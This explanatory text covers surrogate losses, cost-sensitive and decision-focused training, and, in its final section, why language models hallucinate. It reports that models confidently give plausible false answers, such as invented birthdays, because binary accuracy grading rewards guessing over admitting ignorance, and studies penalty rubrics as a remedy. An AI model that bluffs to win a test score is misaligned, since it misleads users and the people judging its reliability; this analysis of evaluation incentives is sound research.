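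Real problems may also depend on fewer dimensions than their inputs have. A photograph of a handwritten zero still shows a zero if it is shifted, slightly bent or made brighter. Petersen and Voigtlaender model this with a smooth function that reduces the $D$ inputs to $k$ features, followed by a decision that depends only on those features. The exponent in the size of the network then becomes $p(k-1)/\beta$. If 784 pixels reduced to 11 features and the decision boundary had smoothness 5, halving the error would take 4 times as many weights instead of about $10^{47}$ times as many. But the constant still depends on $D$, and the proof uses a very large, unspecified number of layers. The theorem also assumes that suitable features exist, which would need to be established for each problem.

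Sometimes a designer can supply the feature. If the clinic's network received the distance from the centre of the disc as an input, a single cut-off would replace the 32 sides of the polygon and classify every point correctly.

A network that can represent a function may still fail to learn it. An artificial task used by Chew Chia and colleagues shows this for one network design. After training on ten observations with a hundred actions each, the network reproduced all four groups of actions at those observations, so it could represent the choice. After training on 1,000 observations with one action each, it reproduced only one group at each. With 100,000 such observation-action pairs, it learned to combine evidence from neighbouring observations and recovered all four groups. The failure at 1,000 pairs came from too little data, so a larger network would not have fixed it.

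## Choosing a loss the network can be trained on

A designer may know which metric matters and still be unable to train on it. Suppose the clinic's network gives each patient a score and flags those who score above zero. If a small change in the weights raises an ill patient's score from −0.3 to −0.2, the score has improved but the network still doesn't flag the patient, so the zero-one loss is still 1. As with the single cut-off, the gradient is zero, so gradient descent can't tell which way to change the weights. Other ways of searching for the best weights rarely help. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) note in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* that finding the rule with the fewest training errors is computationally intractable for many kinds of model.

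Designers therefore train on a surrogate loss whose gradient can guide training. Let $y$ be 1 for an ill patient and −1 for a healthy one, and $f(x)$ be the score. The margin $m=y\,f(x)$ is positive when the decision is right, and grows as the score moves further to the correct side of zero.

| Loss | Formula | At $m=-2$ | At $m=0.5$ | At $m=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 1 if $m\le 0$, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
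| Hinge | $\max(0,1-m)$ | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-m})$ | 2.13 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Exponential | $e^{-m}$ | 7.39 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

The logistic loss is the same as log loss when the network turns its score into a probability with the formula $1/(1+e^{-f(x)})$. The three surrogates differ most on bad mistakes. At a margin of −5, the hinge loss is 6, the logistic loss is about 5 and the exponential loss is 148. So one wrong diagnosis in the records can strongly affect a network trained on the exponential loss.

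All three surrogates are convex, which means that a straight line between two points on the curve never passes below it. If the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, the whole training loss is also convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is higher than the global one. Bartlett and colleagues remarked in 2006 that convex methods had largely displaced neural networks. Neural networks have since come back into use, trained with the same losses. Their training loss is not convex in the weights, but the surrogate still gives it a slope that gradient descent can follow.

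A smoothed step such as $1-\tanh(m)$ looks more like the zero-one loss, but it has almost no slope where the network is badly wrong. At a margin of −5 its slope is about 0.0002, compared with 1 at a margin of zero, so the worst mistakes barely affect the weights.

### When a surrogate leads to the right decisions

Minimising a surrogate is only useful if the result also has a low error rate. Take all the patients with the same inputs, and let $\eta$ be the probability that one of them is ill. If the network gives them the score $s$, their expected loss under a surrogate $\phi$ is

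$$\eta\,\phi(s)+(1-\eta)\,\phi(-s)$$

In the clinic's three bands, $\eta$ is 0.6, 0.05 and 0.8. The scores with the lowest expected loss are 1, −1 and 1 for the hinge loss, and about 0.41, −2.94 and 1.39 for the logistic loss. The exponential loss gives half the logistic scores. The scores for all three losses have the same signs as the Bayes-optimal decisions, which flag the low and high bands.

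Bartlett and colleagues call a loss classification-calibrated if, whenever $\eta$ is not 1/2, the best score with the wrong sign has a strictly higher expected loss than the best score overall. They prove that this condition is equivalent to consistency, which means that for every population and every sequence of rules, if the surrogate risk approaches its minimum, the error rate approaches the Bayes error rate.

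A convex loss is consistent if and only if it is differentiable at a margin of zero and its slope there, $\phi'(0)$, is negative. This condition is sufficient because it determines the sign of the expected loss's slope at $s=0$, which is $(2\eta-1)\,\phi'(0)$. If $\eta$ is above 1/2, that slope is negative, so raising the score slightly above zero lowers the expected loss. Because the expected loss is convex, its lowest point must be at a positive score.

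The hinge, logistic and exponential losses all pass this test. Bartlett and colleagues also give a convex loss that fails. It equals $e^{-2m}$ for negative margins and $e^{-m}$ for positive ones, so it has a kink at zero. When $\eta$ is between 1/3 and 2/3, the best score under this loss is 0. The clinic's low-hormone patients, 60% of whom are ill, would therefore get a score that doesn't point to either decision.

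Consistency describes a limit that no trained network reaches. For rules short of the limit, Bartlett and colleagues prove

$$\psi\big(R(f)-R^*\big)\le R_\phi(f)-R_\phi^*$$

where $R$ is the error rate, $R_\phi$ the surrogate risk, and a star marks the lowest possible value of each. The function $\psi$ depends on the surrogate. For the hinge loss $\psi(\theta)=\theta$, so a rule within 0.01 of the lowest hinge risk has an error rate within 0.01 of the Bayes optimum. For the exponential loss $\psi(\theta)=1-\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$, and the same 0.01 guarantees only that the error rate is within 0.14.

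The difference comes from patients whose probability of illness is near 1/2. Suppose 55% of the patients with certain inputs are ill. Leaving them all unflagged adds 0.1 to that group's error rate compared with flagging them all. A score just below zero leaves them unflagged but raises their exponential loss only 0.005 above its minimum, so training does little to correct it. The same score raises the hinge loss 0.1 above its minimum. The guarantee for the exponential loss improves when few patients have a probability near 1/2.

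The hinge loss has a kink at a margin of 1, which slows optimisation. On a convex problem, the distance from the best fit shrinks like $1/T$ after $T$ steps for a smooth loss, but like $1/\sqrt T$ for the hinge loss. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) combines the advantages of both with a loss that is a straight line between margins of −1 and 1 and curves smoothly outside that range. On CIFAR-10 with corrupted labels, it beat log loss by 2.6%. The rates for convex problems do not carry over directly to deep networks, so experiments like this one are needed to show how much the smoother shape matters there.

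*Beyond Surrogates* (Pu, Lian and Chen, 2026) explains that two metrics can also be consistent with the same surrogate and still move in opposite directions during training. Suppose a search engine ranks 100 pages, two of them relevant. One version puts the relevant pages in positions 1 and 60, and another puts them in positions 10 and 11. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), a common metric, is the share of relevant-irrelevant pairs in the right order. It rises from 0.70 for the first version to 0.91 for the second, yet a user who looks at only the top five results finds one relevant page in the first version and none in the second. A perfect ranking would be best by both measures, but real rankings are imperfect, so one measure can improve while the other gets worse.

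### When the network cannot represent every function

Bartlett and colleagues' consistency result assumes that training can choose among all measurable functions, which excludes only pathological cases. They assume this to separate the effect of the surrogate from those of a limited network and a finite sample. The inequality with $\psi$ still holds for a limited network, but if no function in the hypothesis class comes near the lowest possible surrogate risk, the right-hand side never approaches zero. The guarantee then allows a high error rate even after perfect training.

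In practice, two surrogates that are both consistent over all functions can pick different rules from a limited class. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) cites 2013 experiments by Philip Long and Rocco Servedio in which losses that were consistent for the class in use, but not over all functions, did significantly better than a loss that was consistent over all functions.

A surrogate is $\mathcal H$-consistent if approaching its lowest risk within the hypothesis class $\mathcal H$ also means approaching the lowest target risk within $\mathcal H$. An $\mathcal H$-consistency bound makes this quantitative, so that it also applies to a network that training has not brought all the way to the optimum. In Mohri and Zhong's form it is

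$$R(h)-R(\mathcal H)+M(\mathcal H)\le\Gamma\big(R_\phi(h)-R_\phi(\mathcal H)+M_\phi(\mathcal H)\big)$$

where $h$ is the trained rule, $R(\mathcal H)$ and $R_\phi(\mathcal H)$ are the lowest risks in the class, and $\Gamma$ is an increasing function with $\Gamma(0)=0$. The new quantity $M$ is the minimizability gap. To calculate it, find the lowest expected loss that any function in the class can achieve at each input, allowing a different function each time, and average the results. The gap is the lowest risk of a single function in the class minus this average.

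Better training can reduce $R_\phi(h)-R_\phi(\mathcal H)$ but not the gap $M_\phi(\mathcal H)$. The gap never exceeds the surrogate's approximation error, and equals it when the class can give any single input any score, as straight lines with unlimited slope and intercept can. The bound then reduces to the classical one, so dropping the assumption gains nothing. The bounds are more informative for classes that limit the scores, and Zhong derives them for linear models and one-hidden-layer networks with bounded weights.

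### Weighting mistakes by their cost

The clinic can apply its doctors' 25-to-1 weighting of missed cases against false alarms after training on plain log loss, by using the threshold of 1/26. It can also build the weighting into the loss by multiplying the log loss of every ill patient by 25. If the true probability of illness is $p$, the ideal output of the weighted network is

$$\frac{25p}{25p+(1-p)}$$

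which gives 0.97, 0.57 and 0.99 for the three bands. All are above 1/2, so a network that flags at 1/2 examines everyone, just as the threshold of 1/26 does on the unweighted probabilities. With an unrestricted class, the two methods always lead to the same decisions.

A cost-agnostic loss, such as plain log loss, trains the network to estimate probabilities without considering the costs of mistakes, while a cost-sensitive loss includes those costs. *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency* (Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe, 2025, revised 2026) shows that the two can lead to different results when the model class is limited.

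In their main example, positive and negative cases are equally common and each case has two inputs. The input $x_2$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a positive case, $x_1$ follows a bell curve centred on $x_2$, and for a negative case one centred on $-x_2$, both with standard deviation $x_2$. The probability that a case is positive is then $1/(1+e^{-2x_1/x_2})$. If a missed positive costs five times as much as a false alarm, the best rule flags a case when this probability is at least 1/6, which works out as

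$$x_1\ge -0.80\,x_2$$

The decision surface is a sloping straight line, so a linear model can represent it. But changing the sign of $x_1$ and swapping the labels leaves the population the same, so the best linear model under plain log loss ignores $x_2$ and scores cases by $x_1$ alone. Moving its threshold only moves a fixed cut-off for $x_1$. The right cut-off is −0.80 when $x_2$ is 1 and −0.08 when $x_2$ is 0.1, so no fixed value works for both. Finocchiaro and colleagues prove that the model fails at every threshold.

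They also prove that a hinge loss weighted by the two costs succeeds whenever the class contains the best decision boundary, under a mild further condition. The linear models in their proof squash each score into the range from −1 to 1, where the hinge loss is just $1-m$. As a function of the unsquashed score, this loss is an S-shaped curve with flat ends, like the smoothed step. The guarantee applies to the best possible weights, which gradient descent may not find because the gradient is close to zero at the flat ends.

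Weighted log loss has a weaker guarantee. In a second example with four groups, a linear rule can decide every case correctly, but minimizing weighted log loss gives a linear rule that misclassifies a group containing 5% of the cases. That group's score is just on the wrong side of zero, so a small change of threshold would correct the error.

Finocchiaro and colleagues tested the losses on this artificial problem and three public datasets. The table gives the cost of mistakes on test data. For the tuned column, they trained with plain log loss, then searched for the decision rule with the lowest cost on separate validation data. The last column shows results for piecewise linear losses that extend the weighted hinge to more than two outcomes.

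| Task | Model | Plain log loss | Plain, tuned | Weighted log loss | Hinge type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial problem | Linear | 0.427 | 0.391 | 0.313 | 0.304 |
| | Four-layer network | 0.370 | 0.331 | 0.317 | 0.303 |
| Credit risk | Linear | 0.756 | 0.626 | 0.573 | 0.572 |
| | Four-layer network | 0.747 | 0.614 | 0.602 | 0.608 |
| Student outcomes | Linear | 0.639 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.584 |
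| | Four-layer network | 0.622 | 0.589 | 0.677 | 0.574 |
| Diabetes | Linear | 0.673 | 0.655 | 0.660 | 0.675 |
| | Four-layer network | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.657 | 0.652 |

The results on the artificial problem and the credit data fit the theory. Tuning the threshold closed part of the gap for a linear model and, on the credit data, nearly all of it for the larger network. The results on the other two tasks, which have three possible outcomes, fit it less clearly. For a linear model on the diabetes data, tuned log loss was slightly better than either cost-sensitive loss. The larger network trained on plain log loss did worse there than the linear model, which suggests a problem in training rather than a lack of capacity.

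A model trained with a cost-sensitive loss makes more mistakes overall if that lowers their total cost. On the credit data, where one kind of mistake costs five times as much as the other, the linear model's accuracy fell from 72% with plain log loss to 59% with the hinge-type loss.

### A better fit that gives a worse decision

In some problems, how much a mistake matters varies from case to case. Suppose three equally large groups of patients have disease severity $x=0$, 1 and 2, and a treatment changes their life expectancy by −1, −1 and 10 months on average. The clinic wants to predict the benefit from $x$ and treat the groups with a positive prediction. Its model has to be a straight line.

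The line with the lowest squared error is $5.5x-2.83$. It predicts −2.83, 2.67 and 8.17, with a total squared error of about 20. The prediction for the middle group is positive, so the clinic treats those patients and shortens their lives by a month on average. The line $x-1.5$ predicts −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5, which leads to the right decision for all three groups. Its total squared error is about 91, mostly because it predicts a gain of half a month for the group that gains ten.

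Squared error falls most when the line moves closer to the large value at $x=2$, even though the decision there is already clear. This lifts the line above zero at $x=1$, where a small change can flip the decision. The minimizability gap for squared error is 20, because the best single line has an error of 20 while the class could fit each group perfectly on its own. The gap for the decisions is zero, because a single line gets them all right.

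The conflict comes from the limited class of functions. The quadratic $5.5x^2-5.5x-1$ passes through all three points, so its squared error is zero and all its decisions are correct. In practice, networks often fall short as the line does, because of the shape of the decision surface.

Here a new threshold would also solve the problem. If the clinic kept the least-squares line but treated only patients with a predicted benefit above 5 months, it would treat the right group. This works because the line ranks the groups correctly, unlike the linear model in Finocchiaro and colleagues' example. But the clinic could find the new threshold only by checking the decisions, since a predicted benefit of 2.67 months looks like a good reason to treat. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) describes a common practice of choosing the prediction method by a general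 measure of accuracy and then choosing the decision thresholds.

### Training on the decision

Decision-focused learning trains a model on the quality of the decisions that follow from its predictions. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) sets out the approach for problems in which a program predicts unknown quantities and a solver uses them to find the best decision. For example, a delivery firm predicts the travel time on every road and a solver picks the fastest route. An error on a road that no sensible route would use is harmless, but an error of the same size on a bridge that two good routes depend on may lead the solver to pick a slower route.

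Let $c$ be the list of true costs, $\hat c$ the predicted costs, and $w^*(c)$ the best decision when the costs are $c$. The regret is

$$c^\top w^*(\hat c)-c^\top w^*(c)$$

which is the true cost of the decision based on the predictions, minus the true cost of the best decision. In the treatment example, the cost of treating a group is minus its benefit. The least-squares line has a total regret of 1, from the middle group, and $x-1.5$ has a regret of 0.

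Regret has the same defect as the zero-one loss, because it is flat except where it jumps. As $a$ falls from 1 in the line $5.5x+a$, the regret is 2 until $a$ reaches 0, then 1 until $a$ reaches −5.5, then 0 until $a$ reaches −11, where the clinic stops treating the third group and the regret jumps to 10. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) describes the same pattern for decisions in general, where gradients through the solver are zero or undefined.

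Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore derived a convex surrogate that is never smaller than the regret, known as SPO+:

$$\max_{w\in S}\{c^\top w-2\hat c^\top w\}+2\hat c^\top w^*(c)-c^\top w^*(c)$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed decisions. For a treatment with true benefit $b$ and predicted benefit $\hat b$, this simplifies to $\max(0,\,|b|-2\hat b)$ if $b$ is positive and $\max(0,\,|b|+2\hat b)$ if it is negative. It is a hinge loss whose size depends on what is at stake. The loss is zero once the prediction is on the correct side of zero by at least half the true benefit or harm.

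| Model | Squared error | SPO+ | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.5x-2.83$ | 20.2 | 6.3 | 1 |
| $x-1.5$ | 90.8 | 9 | 0 |
| $5.5x-6$ | 50.3 | 0 | 0 |
| $5.5x^2-5.5x-1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Minimising SPO+ over straight lines gives a line such as $5.5x-6$, which leads to the correct decision every time. But SPO+ is higher for $x-1.5$ than for the least-squares line, even though $x-1.5$ leads to better decisions. So until training gets close to the minimum, a lower SPO+ does not always mean lower regret.

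Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that SPO+ is consistent with the regret if the distribution of costs is continuous and symmetric about its mean. Liu and Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, add bounds that convert excess SPO+ risk into excess regret. The symmetry condition is a real restriction. Suppose patients with the same inputs lose 1 month with probability 0.8 and gain 10 with probability 0.2. The average benefit is 1.2 months, so the clinic should treat them. The expected SPO+ loss between $\hat b=-0.5$ and $\hat b=5$ is

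$$0.8(1+2\hat b)+0.2(10-2\hat b)=2.8+1.2\hat b$$

and it is lowest at $\hat b=-0.5$, which means no treatment. Squared error would lead to a prediction of 1.2 and the right decision. A designer should therefore be careful with SPO+ when a few patients gain a lot and most lose a little.

When costs enter the problem linearly, as here, the optimal decision depends only on the mean cost. Squared error is therefore also consistent, even if the cost distribution is not symmetric. The case for SPO+ applies when the model is too limited to predict the mean well.

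### Getting a gradient through the solver

SPO+ avoids differentiating the solver. Its slope with respect to the predicted costs is $2\big(w^*(c)-w^*(2\hat c-c)\big)$, so each training step only has to compare two decisions. The program can store $w^*(c)$, but it has to solve for $w^*(2\hat c-c)$ again for every example at every step. This is fast for a yes-or-no treatment decision but can be very slow for a fleet of vans.

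*Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) reviews several alternatives. If the best decision changes smoothly with the costs, the program can differentiate through the solver. Designers can sometimes create this smoothness by adding a penalty that favours compromise decisions, though the solver then solves a slightly different problem. A network can also learn to imitate the solver, which is faster but adds errors, or it can skip the cost predictions and output the decision.

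*Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) shows that in smooth problems, the gradient of the regret is the gradient of the squared error with the parts that cannot affect the decision removed, as long as the same constraints remain binding. For example, if an investor has to divide a fixed sum among several funds, overestimating every return by 2 percentage points produces squared error but no regret, because the best division stays the same.

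When constraints are uncertain, a plan may also turn out to be impossible. If a van's planned route uses a bridge that is closed, the route's regret depends on what the driver does next. *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection* (2026) requires the designer to specify a rule for correcting such plans, and measures regret after the correction.

### Whether the model is nearly right

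In shortest-path experiments, Elmachtoub and Grigas found that the advantage of their SPO+ loss generally grew as the true relationship became more nonlinear. When the relationship was highly nonlinear, a linear model trained with SPO+ even beat random forests, a much more flexible method.

In *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) studied when the advantage disappears. They call a model misspecified when its family of distributions does not include the true one. This is a limit on the hypothesis class, not a mismatch between the domain goal and the loss. They compared ordinary fitting, which picks the parameters that make the data most probable, with picking the parameters whose decisions would have performed best on the same data.

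One of their examples is a shop that has to order stock before it knows the demand. Unsold stock and lost sales have different costs, so the best order is a quantile of demand, as with the pinball loss. If the shop assumes that demand follows a bell curve but real demand is strongly skewed, ordinary fitting matches the average and the spread but can put the quantile in the wrong place, and more data will not correct this. Training on cost instead matches the quantile to the data. If demand does follow a bell curve, ordinary fitting gives a more precise quantile, because it uses every day's sales to locate the curve, while training on cost depends mostly on a few busy days.

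Elmachtoub and colleagues prove a general version of this for finite samples. They measure how wrong the model is by how much worse the decisions from ordinary fitting would be, even with unlimited data, than the best decision the model family can produce. When this gap is large, training on decisions is much less likely than ordinary fitting to lead to high regret. When the gap is small, even if it isn't zero, ordinary fitting can be better at avoiding very large regrets. Earlier theory, which assumed unlimited data, had implied that training on decisions becomes better as soon as the model is even slightly wrong.

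Training on decisions reduces the approximation error that matters for the decision, while ordinary fitting often has lower estimation error because it uses more of the information in each example. The theorems cover families with a fixed set of parameters and a single decision problem, without inputs that vary from case to case. They support the general trade-off, but a designer cannot use them to work out how large a neural network has to be before ordinary fitting gives better decisions.

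### Picking a loss in practice

Plain log loss or squared error is a sensible place to start, with a decision rule that accounts for how bad each type of error is. This is the most flexible choice if those judgments may change or differ between users. If the clinic's doctors decided that a missed case was only as bad as 10 false alarms, the threshold would rise to 1/11 and the clinic would stop flagging the middle band. A network trained to the optimum of a hinge loss weighted 25 to 1 would give all three bands a score of 1, so the doctors couldn't use its scores to decide which to drop.

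The designer can then check whether the model's limits are affecting decisions by training a larger network, or by replacing the theoretical threshold with one tuned on validation data. If either change lowers the cost of mistakes on held-out data, the predicted probabilities are probably inaccurate near the decision threshold. A larger network is often the simplest remedy. If the network has to stay small because it runs on a phone or must answer within milliseconds, a cost-weighted loss is worth trying, provided the costs are fixed and known. Weighted log loss is easy to implement and still lets the designer recover a probability. The hinge-type losses have the stronger guarantee for small models, but Finocchiaro and colleagues' results are mixed, so it makes sense to test both.

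Decision-focused training suits problems in which a solver combines many predictions and the cost of an error depends on where it occurs. It needs enough computing time to run the solver during training, and it is most promising when the model is clearly too simple and cannot be made larger. A designer can also combine it with training on prediction loss. In *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025) use the gradient of the prediction loss to steer the gradient of the decision loss, and reduce the prediction gradient's influence as training goes on. They report lower regret and more stable training, including in cases where training on one of the two losses alone works poorly.

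Calculating regret also requires data on how the alternatives would have turned out. A delivery firm can measure traffic on roads its vans did not take, but a clinic never sees how the same patient does both with and without treatment. The clinic has to estimate the treatment's benefit from a randomised trial or from comparisons between similar patients, and any error in those estimates becomes part of the loss.

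## Scoring guesses and "I don't know" in language models

The clinic's network either flags a patient or doesn't, but a language model that answers factual questions can also output "I don't know". How developers score that option affects how often the model makes things up. Users want a correct answer or, failing that, an admission of ignorance, but they sometimes get a hallucination, a plausible but false statement. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in the right season.

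Developers train a language model in two stages. Pretraining fits it to a huge collection of text using log loss, and post-training adjusts it to be more useful, often by reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to both stages.

### From writing text to judging it

Their analysis of pretraining links writing text to an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. Count a statement as accepted if its probability is above $1/|\mathcal E|$, where $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of plausible errors. Then

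$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own statements that are errors, $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is its misclassification rate on the test, and $|\mathcal V|$ is the number of valid statements. The calibration term $\delta$ is the absolute difference between the total probability the model gives the accepted statements and their share of the training text. The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, so bad data cannot explain the result.

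Suppose the model has to state the birthday of somebody who never appeared in its training text. With no evidence favoring any date, it gives each one a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the true one. True statements make up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. No statement is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, and the model is actually wrong 364 times in 365.

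*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the work, gives a short proof. An accepted false statement adds at most $1/(2|\mathcal E|)$ to the misclassification rate, because all the errors together make up only half the test. But the model generates it with probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, more than twice as much. For rejected true statements, the argument uses $\delta$. If $\delta$ is small, the model gives the rejected statements about as much total probability as they have in the training text. The true ones among them account for at most $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ of this, since the model gives each a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal E|$. The rest must go to false statements.

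### Why log loss keeps the calibration term small

Take a pretrained model and multiply the probability of every accepted statement by a number $s$, then rescale all the probabilities so that they still add up to 1. If the accepted statements have total probability $a$ under the model and make up a share $b$ of the training text, the log loss changes by

$$\log\big(1+(s-1)a\big)-b\log s$$

The slope of this expression at $s=1$ is $a-b$, and its absolute value is $\delta$. If the model gives these statements 70% of its probability but they make up only 60% of the text, the slope is 0.1, and a slightly smaller $s$ lowers the loss. If the network can make this kind of adjustment, the slope is zero at a minimum of the loss, so $\delta$ is zero too. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model's probabilities matched its accuracy well after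 pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning.

A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, but its $\delta$ is large because the training text usually states the fact. When the fact is a date, the model's log loss is infinite because it gives the true date a probability of zero, whereas spreading the probability evenly over the year gives a loss of only log 365, or about 5.9. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem, because log loss is lowest when the model abstains as often as the text's author did, and the author may have known facts that the model does not.

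### Facts that appear only once

Log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, so its Bayes optimum is the true distribution of text. If that text contains no falsehoods, a model at the optimum generates none. The errors that Kalai and colleagues derive for pretraining therefore arise because training falls short of the optimum, and the 2026 version of their paper divides them into estimation error and approximation error.

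Wrong answers about birthdays are a case of estimation error, because no pattern connects a person's name to a date. The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training examples, divided by the number of examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the theory implies that a pretrained model will answer at least about 20% of birthday questions incorrectly.

The model may well memorise the facts that appear only once in its training data. The errors come from facts that never appear there, and the singleton rate estimates how common those are. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

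The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ s_1-\delta-\frac{2}{K}-\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt N}$$

where $s_1$ is the singleton rate, $N$ the number of training examples and $K$ the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays $K$ is 364, so $2/K$ is about half a percentage point. The last term is 12 points for a million examples and 1.5 points for 100 million. With a singleton rate of 20% and $\delta$ at zero, the guaranteed error rate is therefore about 8% in the smaller case and 18% in the larger one. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get down to roughly the singleton rate, so the bound could not be much higher.

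The theory fits the observation that models rarely get a country's capital or Einstein's birthday wrong, since the training text repeats both many times. It fits invented references to books and articles less well. Authors, journals and libraries repeat a publication's details, so the singleton rate for these details should be low, yet models have often made them up. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may be a poor way to store titles.

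### Models too weak for the concept

More data does not help when the model cannot represent the pattern. Trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the two words before it. Take two sentences that are equally common, "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind". In both, the last two words before the gap are "out of", so a trigram model must treat them alike. If it continues with "her mind" with probability $q$ and "his mind" otherwise, its error rate is

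$$\tfrac12(1-q)+\tfrac12 q=\tfrac12$$

whatever $q$ is. This is approximation error, and a model that takes in more of the sentence can avoid it.

Newer models have had similar trouble with spelling. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives the word in chunks, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D.

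### Right-or-wrong grading

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it lacks a fact, but the usual binary grading discourages this. It gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability $q$ of being right earns $q$ points on average, which is more than 0 unless the guess is certain to be wrong, so abstaining never scores better than guessing.

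Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from popular rankings of language models. Nine used binary grading, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for expressing uncertainty. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so the scores influence the final model even when it isn't trained on them. In much reinforcement learning, binary grading shapes the model directly, because the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

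OpenAI's web page *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. On accuracy, o4-mini scored two percentage points higher, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

The score is misspecified, and better training on it makes the problem worse. But the evidence that grading sustains hallucination is indirect. The figures show that accuracy favours a model that guesses, not how often developers have rejected a more cautious version for that reason.

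### A penalty for mistakes

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for wrong answers. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence $t$, give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-t/(1-t)$ for a mistake. A guess with probability $q$ of being right then earns

$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

on average, which is positive exactly when $q$ is above $t$. The clinic's threshold of 1/26 came from the same kind of calculation.

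| Confidence target $t$ | Penalty for a mistake | Average score of a guess at confidence 0.3 | At confidence 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (binary grading) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6 | −1 |

The 2025 version gives a penalty of 2 for $t=0.75$, but that penalty makes guessing worthwhile above a confidence of 2/3. The 2026 version gives the correct penalty of 3. With a penalty of 1, the SimpleQA scores become −0.51 for o4-mini and −0.04 for GPT-5-thinking-mini, so both models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

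Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that several school and university entrance exams have used. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, an approach they call an open rubric. Otherwise developers will disagree about how cautious a model should be, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. When the penalty is stated, a single model can be as cautious or bold as the instructions require.

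They tested this on SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025. They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucination, in which the model answers twice, compares the answers and abstains if they disagree. Each cell below gives the score without this check and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, no rubric | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.46, 0.55 |
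| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When scoring includes a penalty, the check raises every model's score, whether or not the question states the penalty. The penalty alone is therefore enough to reverse the incentive. Stating the penalty in the question also makes the models abstain more and score higher, even without the check.

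Kalai and colleagues also report that the check helped slightly when the stated penalty for mistakes was zero. But in that condition they used a different procedure, which picked the better of two answers and never abstained. Instructions alone had limited effect. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they were still answering many questions on which they should have abstained.

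### Training with the penalty

If instructions are not enough, a developer can use the penalty as the reward in reinforcement learning. Earlier projects trained with one fixed penalty, which builds in one level of caution. A 2025 attempt varied the penalty and stated the target $t$ in each prompt, but the model behaved almost the same at every target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced this failure to the training algorithm.

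That algorithm, GRPO, generates a group of responses to each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the responses are right and half are wrong. With $t=0.5$, the rewards are 1 and −1, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the training signals are 1 and −1. With $t=0.9$, the rewards are 1 and −9, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so the signals are again 1 and −1. Because of the division, the size of the penalty affects the signals only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

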